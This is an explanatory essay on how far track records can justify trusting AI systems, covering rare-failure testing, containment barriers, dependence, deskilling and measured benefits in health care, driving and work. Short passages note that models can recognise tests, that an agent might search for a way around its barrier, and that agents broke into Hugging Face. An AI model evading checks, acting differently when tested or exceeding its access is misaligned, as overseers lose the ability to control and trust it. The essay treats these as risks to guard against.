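Using models from several developers helps only partly. Engineers have tried something similar with conventional software, asking separate teams to write versions of the same program so that one could cover for another's mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that this improves reliability somewhat. But the gain is smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, because an input that is difficult for one program is often difficult for another. Models from different AI companies may be even more alike, since their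 developers train them on much of the same internet material.

### Testing for very rare failures

Long before modern AI, aviation regulators wanted critical systems in airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that software met such a standard. They calculated that if an engineer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the engineer would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion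 hours, or about 114,000 years.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one military command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so engineers cannot simply apply the old program's record to the repaired one. Developers who retrain a model face the same difficulty.

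A developer might instead appeal to its history of safe products. Under the same assumption of no prior opinion, if all n of its products so far have been safe, the probability that the next one will be safe is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For a company that has released ten models, all safe, that is 11/12, so there is about an 8% chance that the eleventh will not be safe. This estimate is optimistic if the new model is more capable than the old ones.

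An engineer who understands how a structure fails needs to test it far less. She can load a bridge beyond anything it will carry in use, and if it holds, she has good reason to trust it under ordinary traffic, because lighter loads strain it less. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable scale of strain, so a program may handle a thousand difficult inputs and fail on an easy one that combines two conditions in an unexpected way. People who understand a system can draw conclusions about situations they have not tested, but from its record alone they can judge only situations like those it has already faced.

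Regulators have sometimes accepted software without this kind of proof. *Design for Validation* recounts that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 although its head of avionics admitted that the agency could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Regulators relied on good engineering practice instead. But engineers had written that software line by line and could inspect it, which nobody can do with the weights of a frontier model.

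Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their argument still held after twenty years. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation was accurate. They also said that the limit to what testing can prove depends on the system and the available evidence, and denied having set a fixed one. Where the evidence falls short, they thought the honest options were to deploy the system with limited confidence or not to deploy it. A society could also lower the requirement, but it should then openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk.

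### The conditions that made drug trials work

Drug trials avoid most of these problems because of five conditions:

- The product is stable. Next year's tablets contain the same substance as those in the trial.
- The trials are largely independent. One patient's bad reaction does not make the next patient's more likely.
- Exposure is gradual. Researchers give a drug to a few volunteers, then to larger groups, before doctors prescribe it to millions.
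- Harm is mostly confined to the patient. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because resistant bacteria can spread.
- The product does not respond to being tested. A tablet works in the same way whether or not anyone is recording the results.

AI systems differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Condition | Scan-reading tool | Driverless car | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Yes, if the hospital keeps one version | Only between software updates | No: its model, tools and tasks keep changing |
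| Independent trials | Largely, for ordinary errors | Partly: the cars share their software | Hardly: copies share flaws and can work together |
| Gradual exposure | Yes: radiologists can check it at first | Yes: the operator can add one city at a time | Possible, but a release can reach millions in days |
| Confined harm | Mostly to the patient | To people in or near the car, in an ordinary crash | No: it can affect outside systems |
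| No response to testing | Yes, for a simple image classifier | Probably | No: models can recognise tests |

A track record can justify using the scan reader. If a hospital checks 50,000 scans and finds no case of a particular serious error, the rate of that error is probably below 6 in 100,000. The hospital should test the tool again when it buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients, as Watson's difficulties abroad suggest. It also needs to know when the tool changes. According to *Trust in Medical AI*, the US Food and Drug Administration has introduced a framework that lets AI medical products keep refining their functions, subject to safeguards. These refinements may bring improvements to patients sooner, but the hospital can rely less on tests of an earlier version.

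A good safety record can justify using driverless cars under the conditions in which they have been driven, but millions of miles in a dry city are weak evidence about icy roads. People outside the car also bear some of the risk without having chosen it, so regulators as well as owners need to see the record. Even an excellent record of ordinary driving doesn't measure the risk that a faulty update or a cyberattack will make thousands of cars fail together. The operator can reduce that risk by sending each update to a few cars first and by keeping a separate way to stop the fleet.

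A good record can justify depending on a general agent that people do not understand, but only for the use and permissions that the record covers. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to draft appointment letters. The agent has no access to other systems, and a clerk reads each letter before sending it. A long record of good letters can justify this use, much as a good record can for the scan reader. If the hospital then gives the same agent control of its computer network, the letters are almost no evidence that it will behave safely.

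### When the record is not enough

Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on the system being almost perfect. British guidelines for nuclear power told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Plants that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protection.

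Adding a separate barrier can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to cause serious harm in no more than one task in a million. To show this by testing the agent alone, the hospital would need about 3 million independent tasks without such harm. But if the agent attempts something harmful in at most 1 task in 1,000, and a separate barrier misses at most 1 in 1,000 of those attempts, the combined rate is at most one in a million. About 3,000 successful tests of the agent and 3,000 of the barrier would be enough to support those two limits.

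This works only if the agent and its barrier fail independently. Unlike a valve in a nuclear plant, a capable agent might search for a way around its barrier, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that some can defeat another company's security. If the hospital uses a second copy of the same model as the barrier, both may make the same mistake. Strict limits on what the agent can reach, enforced by simple software that engineers can inspect, are easier to trust. But they also make the agent less useful, which gives its owner a reason to loosen them.

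Some uses leave little room for containment. An agent that runs a national power grid without supervision must be able to switch off power stations, and an agent that defends a country's computer networks may have to act faster than anyone can check. If one error could do irreparable harm on a huge scale, operators cannot safely learn the failure rate by waiting for failures. They would need to understand the agent well enough to predict its behaviour in emergencies it has never encountered. They would also have to test those predictions, because explanations can be wrong, as the breast-cancer surgeons discovered. Interpretability research cannot yet provide such understanding for frontier models. Until it can, a good record in easier work does not justify giving an agent this kind of control.

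## How much does society already depend on AI, and could it do without?

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, but most of them would probably come to little harm if it stopped working tomorrow. Such people use it without depending on it. An organisation that wants to know whether it depends on an AI system can ask three questions:

- How much harm would a sudden loss do?
- How long would a substitute take?
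- Do people still have the skill to notice the system's errors and take over?

Suppose an AI tool reads all of a hospital's 140 daily scans, and it fails. If the hospital still has enough radiologists to read 100 scans a day, and the supplier repairs the tool in three days, 120 patients will get their results late. If the hospital has kept only enough radiologists to read 20 scans a day, and needs 30 days to install another tool, 3,600 patients will get their results late.

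### What the adoption figures measure

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and passed 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. These figures count someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as a doctor who consults it about every patient. More than 100 million users pay or have an employer who pays, which suggests they value it, but even they could usually switch to a competitor's chatbot in minutes.

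The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the past two weeks rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). A firm can answer yes whether it had a chatbot polish one advertisement or could not fill an order without AI. Some economists also found the survey's wording too restrictive when it asked about AI used "in producing goods and services", Mint reported in *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* (late 2025). Other surveys in 2025 gave very different numbers: 37% of Americans used generative AI at work, but only 12.6% of working-age adults did so every day.

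Few small businesses have built their work around AI. In an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey, 86% used it but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The 2,473 respondents had taken part in Goldman Sachs's own programme for entrepreneurs, so they may not be typical.

The US Chamber of Commerce came closer to asking about dependence. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reported in 2026 that, among small firms the Chamber surveyed that used AI, 78% said limiting their access would slow their growth and 75% said it would hurt their bottom line. Slower growth hurts a firm, but the firm can survive it. The Chamber lobbies for businesses, so it has an interest in showing that restrictions would hurt them.

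Researchers also surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, ending in January 2026. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese article on the survey, reports that about 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and more than 90% of firms reported no effect on employment over three years. Removing AI might therefore change little too, but only while firms keep their old methods alongside the new ones, because a firm that has closed its call centre, for example, cannot reopen it in a day.

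Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. An AI developer is not a typical firm, and the figure does not show whether its engineers could still do the work themselves. If they lost access to Claude, the code it had written would keep running, and they would have the most difficulty when they had to repair code that none of them had written.

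### Which sectors could cope with a sudden loss?

If every coding model stopped working, most existing **software** would still run the next day. New features would be late, which is rarely a disaster. Security is a greater worry. Banks already have to hurry to fix flaws that AI tools help people find, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (November 2026). A firm that lost its AI tools while attackers kept theirs could be in serious trouble within days. It could probably switch to another supplier's model in that time, unless all the suppliers' models had failed at once.

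In **finance**, much of the important AI is older than ChatGPT. S&P Global's *AI and banking* reported in 2025 that banks mainly use traditional machine learning to simplify operations, detect fraud and manage risk. A bank that lost its fraud detector would have to let more fraud through, block more honest payments or find people to check payments. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms said that only 2% of their AI uses made decisions fully autonomously, but 46% of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

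All the major US banks now use agents too, in areas such as payments and wealth management. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several banks separated their own agents from critical systems, denied them access to passwords and limited how long they could work, according to unnamed sources cited by Hindustan Times. The News International's *US banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* reported that banks are also testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt operations. Banks that are still testing do not yet know whether their backups work.

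Banks are stricter with agents that belong to their customers. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they would not let outside agents move money in customers' accounts, while Wells Fargo decided to allow agents at the customer's own risk, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Besides safety, banks have a financial motive, since an agent could move idle savings to an account that pays more. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reported that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year. Banks that can refuse these agents do not yet depend on them.

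In **health care**, dependence on AI varies with what hospitals do with the time it saves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. If a hospital then employed 44% fewer readers and the tool failed, each remaining reader would have almost 80% more work (100 ÷ 56 ≈ 1.79). If the hospital had kept those readers and given them other duties, it could call them back the same day.

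Hospitals can also use a system widely without depending on it. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily tell how badly it performed. But they must have been finding most cases without it, so its sudden loss would probably have done little harm.

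The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282 (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, July 2025). These counts do not show what would happen if one of the systems stopped working. Officials would be annoyed to lose a tool that summarises documents, but if a tool that processes benefit claims failed, people could be left without money for food. Caseworkers could take over the claims only if the agency still employed enough of them.

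For **electricity and other infrastructure**, the best official evidence consists of warnings. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners abroad published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on using AI in the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories. They warned that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they advised against letting language models make safety decisions. A long loss of power would do more harm than almost any other failure discussed here. But the guidance gives no figure for how many operators have given AI control over anything essential, so we can't tell from it how dependent the grid is.

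### What happened when a cloud service failed?

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. Two automatic processes had interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database that many other Amazon services needed. The automatic system could not repair the damage, so engineers fixed it by hand, according to Amazon's summary of the outage. They restored the database in about three hours, but the services that relied on it took another 12 to recover fully.

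Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the payment app Venmo failed for many users, and so did the websites of some British banks and the UK tax authority. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also went down. For most people this was a nuisance, because they could pay another way or file a tax form the next day.

Many AI services run on rented computers like these, so the outage is a fair test of what happens when those services disappear for a day, even though no AI model caused it. It is a poor guide to a longer loss or a hidden fault, because everyone noticed the failure at once and Amazon's engineers understood the system well enough to repair it. If a developer found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model, training a replacement could take months. Customers could return to an older version in the meantime, but only if it did not have the same flaw.

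Most organisations could probably do without generative AI for a day, and many for a week, with delays and extra work. Older uses of AI, such as fraud detection, would be harder to give up. People would cope much better if they could still do the work themselves.

### Do people notice when AI is wrong?

Staff know when an outage has disabled an AI, but when it gives bad advice, they may accept it out of automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to win their trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The effect may be smaller in a clinic, because real tools make far fewer mistakes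 and no patient's health was at stake in the experiment.

People can also stop looking for what the AI has missed. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. At these rates, if a tool failed to flag 10 of every 100 cancers, readers would miss about 6 of those 10 with the prompts, compared with about 3 without them.

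Training may not be enough to prevent this. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them seriously wrong advice. The experiment had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. But a single model can advise thousands of hospitals at once, unlike a human expert.

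### Do people lose the skill to work without AI?

The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

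The doctors may simply have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. He also questioned whether doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. In the study, doctors found just as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before. The clinics that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

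Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) saw the result as a management problem. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they argued that doctors who trust AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other things, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They thought this became unsafe only if hospitals let the old skill disappear, and recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

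A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, across 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period of using AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
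| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. A modest loss remains possible, because a true fall from 28% to roughly 23% among the experienced doctors would be within the margin of error.

Both studies may be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the time researchers measured their unaided skill, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up AI permanently, but less so for one whose system fails overnight, because its doctors were relying on AI the day before.

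People who learn with AI may also develop differently from those who already have the skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and reported better later results from those who had trained with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found the opposite among programmers. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task with an unfamiliar set of coding tools and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers most need when a model's code goes wrong. But programmers who asked the AI for explanations did much better than those who just let it write the code.

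Doctors who regularly practice without AI may miss more adenomas during those sessions. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the tool and 22.4% without it over the same months. If that gap is real, a clinic that switched the tool off for 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies would miss adenomas in one or two more patients. That may be acceptable if it keeps doctors ready for a failure, but nobody has established how much practice they need.

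### What is intellectual debt?

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, calls it "intellectual debt" when people use answers that work without knowing why. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he compared this with borrowing money, because people benefit now and put off the work of understanding. Doctors took on such a debt when they prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked, and researchers eventually cleared much of it by finding out.

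A single intellectual debt may do little harm, but the harm can grow when people connect several systems. Zittrain gives the example of two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price for a book about fly genetics at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each rule could make sense alone, since the first undercut a competitor and the second added a profit margin. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round. At one round a day, a $100 book would cost more than $1.7 million after 41 days. The cheapest copy actually reached about $1.7 million before anyone stepped in.

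Anyone who saw both rules could have explained the price in a minute. Neural networks have no such rules to read. Suppose a hospital uses one model to transcribe consultations, a second to summarise them and a third to decide which patients are urgent. If it replaces the first model with a more accurate one, the new transcripts may be worded differently, and the third model may then change which patients it marks as urgent. Each model could still pass its own tests, and the staff would have no obvious place to look for the cause.

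Good records can limit the damage. One source told Hindustan Times that banks need to log which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved its actions. With such a log, the hospital could trace the change in its rankings to the day it replaced the transcription model. But it still wouldn't know what other behavior of the old model its systems relied on, so it couldn't tell a new supplier exactly what to reproduce.

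## What benefits has AI delivered so far?

The best evidence that AI helps people comes from studies that compare people who used an AI system with similar people who did not. Researchers usually measure short-term results, such as how many tumours a radiologist finds. Patients care more about living longer, which takes years to measure and depends on many things besides one tool. In most studies so far, the immediate gain is clear, but the long-term gain is smaller or unproven.

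### Breast-cancer screening

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or one extra cancer for about every 700 women.

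*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, 12% fewer than the 1.76 in the control group. Interval cancers are those doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse by this measure, and they did.

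Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 came to light before the next screening. Taken at face value, this means that most of the extra cancers would not have been noticed in that time. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives. Others might never have done any harm (overdiagnosis), and those women will have had treatment they did not need. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the more hopeful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

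Like Watson for Oncology, screening software may not work equally well everywhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services. The software caught 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, but it raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new mammograms differed from the old ones, and the researchers had to reset the score at which the software raised an alarm.

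AI also helps some doctors find more adenomas during colonoscopies. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without AI. In another, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer developed bowel cancer. Experienced doctors in a Norwegian trial gained nothing from AI, so the benefit probably varies with the doctor's skill.

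### AI assistants for clinicians

A general-purpose model could in principle help with almost any patient, but the evidence for this is weaker. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, which used written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors apparently made poor use of it.

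The best test with real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. While the officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool shows a green tick if all seems well and a red alert if, for example, the officer has not recorded the patient's vital signs.

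*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The officers also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits in which their first notes triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. But when Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

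A later randomised trial at the same clinics had Gates Foundation funding, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report enrolling 9,691 patients and randomly choosing which of 103 clinical officers had the tool. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Some clinics had contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool's effect was somewhere from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The tool may have helped a little, but a large benefit within two weeks is unlikely.

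Experts rated the AI group's notes better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Better notes don't always mean better care, because repeated prompts for details can improve the record more than the treatment. The officers also ignored much of the tool's advice. In 1,000 cases with a red alert, experts judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate 92% of the time, but the officers followed it fully only about 20% of the time. Since 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure anyway, the tool had little room to improve on this measure.

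Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer called Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the problem on any other day. A few such cases would matter greatly to the families but hardly change a two-week average. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients. The model costs 4 cents a patient, so even a small benefit could be worth the money. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, which more than covers that fee, though not necessarily the cost of setting up and running the whole system.

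### Driverless cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has much stronger evidence of preventing serious harm. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone over that distance. Waymo's cars were in about 3, or 95% fewer. They were also in 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

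Luck has a large effect on a count as small as 3. If Waymo's true average over this distance were nearly 9 such crashes, there would still be about a 2.5% chance of seeing 3 or fewer. The real reduction could therefore be closer to 85%, which would still be very large. The distance is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths. Waymo's comparison combines deaths and serious injuries, so it does not show whether the death rate is lower.

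Crash figures for human drivers need adjusting before they can be compared with Waymo's. A robotaxi company has to report crashes that ordinary drivers often don't. Waymo therefore raises the human figure for injuries, assuming that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. It also leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments are sensible, but Waymo chose them and benefits from the result.

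The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argues that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on a wide range of safety measures. It disagrees with Henry Liu, who studies automated vehicles at the University of Michigan and said he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of their safety. A partly independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, supports the article's claim. The IIHS reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and trivial scrapes. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than human drivers.

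The result for all police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had not driven far. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for mileage figures. Other robotaxi companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot tell whether their cars are safer than human drivers.

Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had trouble. They began driving on freeways in 2025, and on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from doing so as an "imminent hazard". Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the same kind of mistake, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways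 after construction zone incidents*.

A Waymo software update meant to fix another fault may also have failed. Federal regulators are investigating why the company's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March 2026.

Waymo has probably spared dozens of people a serious injury. The national benefit is still small because Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, more than 10,000 times the total distance Waymo's cars have driven. Extending Waymo's results to every American road would be a forecast rather than a benefit already delivered.

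### Writing, customer service and programming

Office workers often finish tasks faster with AI. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and randomly chose who could use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. But the tasks were artificial and required no knowledge of a particular company or client.

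In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a firm that introduced an AI assistant gradually, comparing workers who already had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The firm did not assign the assistant at random, so other changes at the same time could have affected the result.

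The evidence on programmers is the most contradictory. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Among 4,867 developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. It recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The study was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 40%, but the result is a strong reason to distrust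 surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, since the developers who gain most from AI may have been the ones who refused. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The refusals show how much these developers value the tools, but the developers in METR's first experiment also valued tools that slowed them down.

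### Learning, and what users would pay

An AI tutor can teach well when teachers design it carefully. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. However, the study covered only two lessons at one very selective university, and the researchers tested students soon after each one. The instructors had also given the tutor worked solutions, so it did not have to solve the problems itself.

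An ordinary chatbot may harm students' learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than classmates who never had one, but 17% worse when they later took an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

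Much of what people gain from chatbots never appears in sales figures, because most users pay nothing. Economists estimate this gain by asking how much someone would need to be paid to give a service up. Collis and Brynjolfsson, in The Wall Street Journal's *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), put the average at $98 a month. With about 82 million American users in 2024, the yearly total is:

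$98 × 12 months × 82 million ≈ $97 billion.

This number is rough because people find it hard to price something they have never had to live without, and a few very keen users may raise the average a lot. It also includes only users' own gains. A pupil might demand $98 to give up the chatbot that writes her essays, even if she would learn more without it.

### Proteins, drugs and proofs

AI's best-verified contribution to science is predicting protein structures. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. In 2020 it did far better than its rivals in a contest where the organisers withheld the laboratory results from competitors.

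DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Some predictions are badly wrong even when the system gives them high confidence scores. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with laboratory data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2024) and recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses. Scientists can do this without understanding the model because they can check important structures by experiment.

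A correct protein structure is only an early step towards a medicine. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted how many drugs discovered with AI had passed each stage of trials. About 80–90% passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. Few of the drugs had reached phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, and only about 40% of those passed, close to the industry average.

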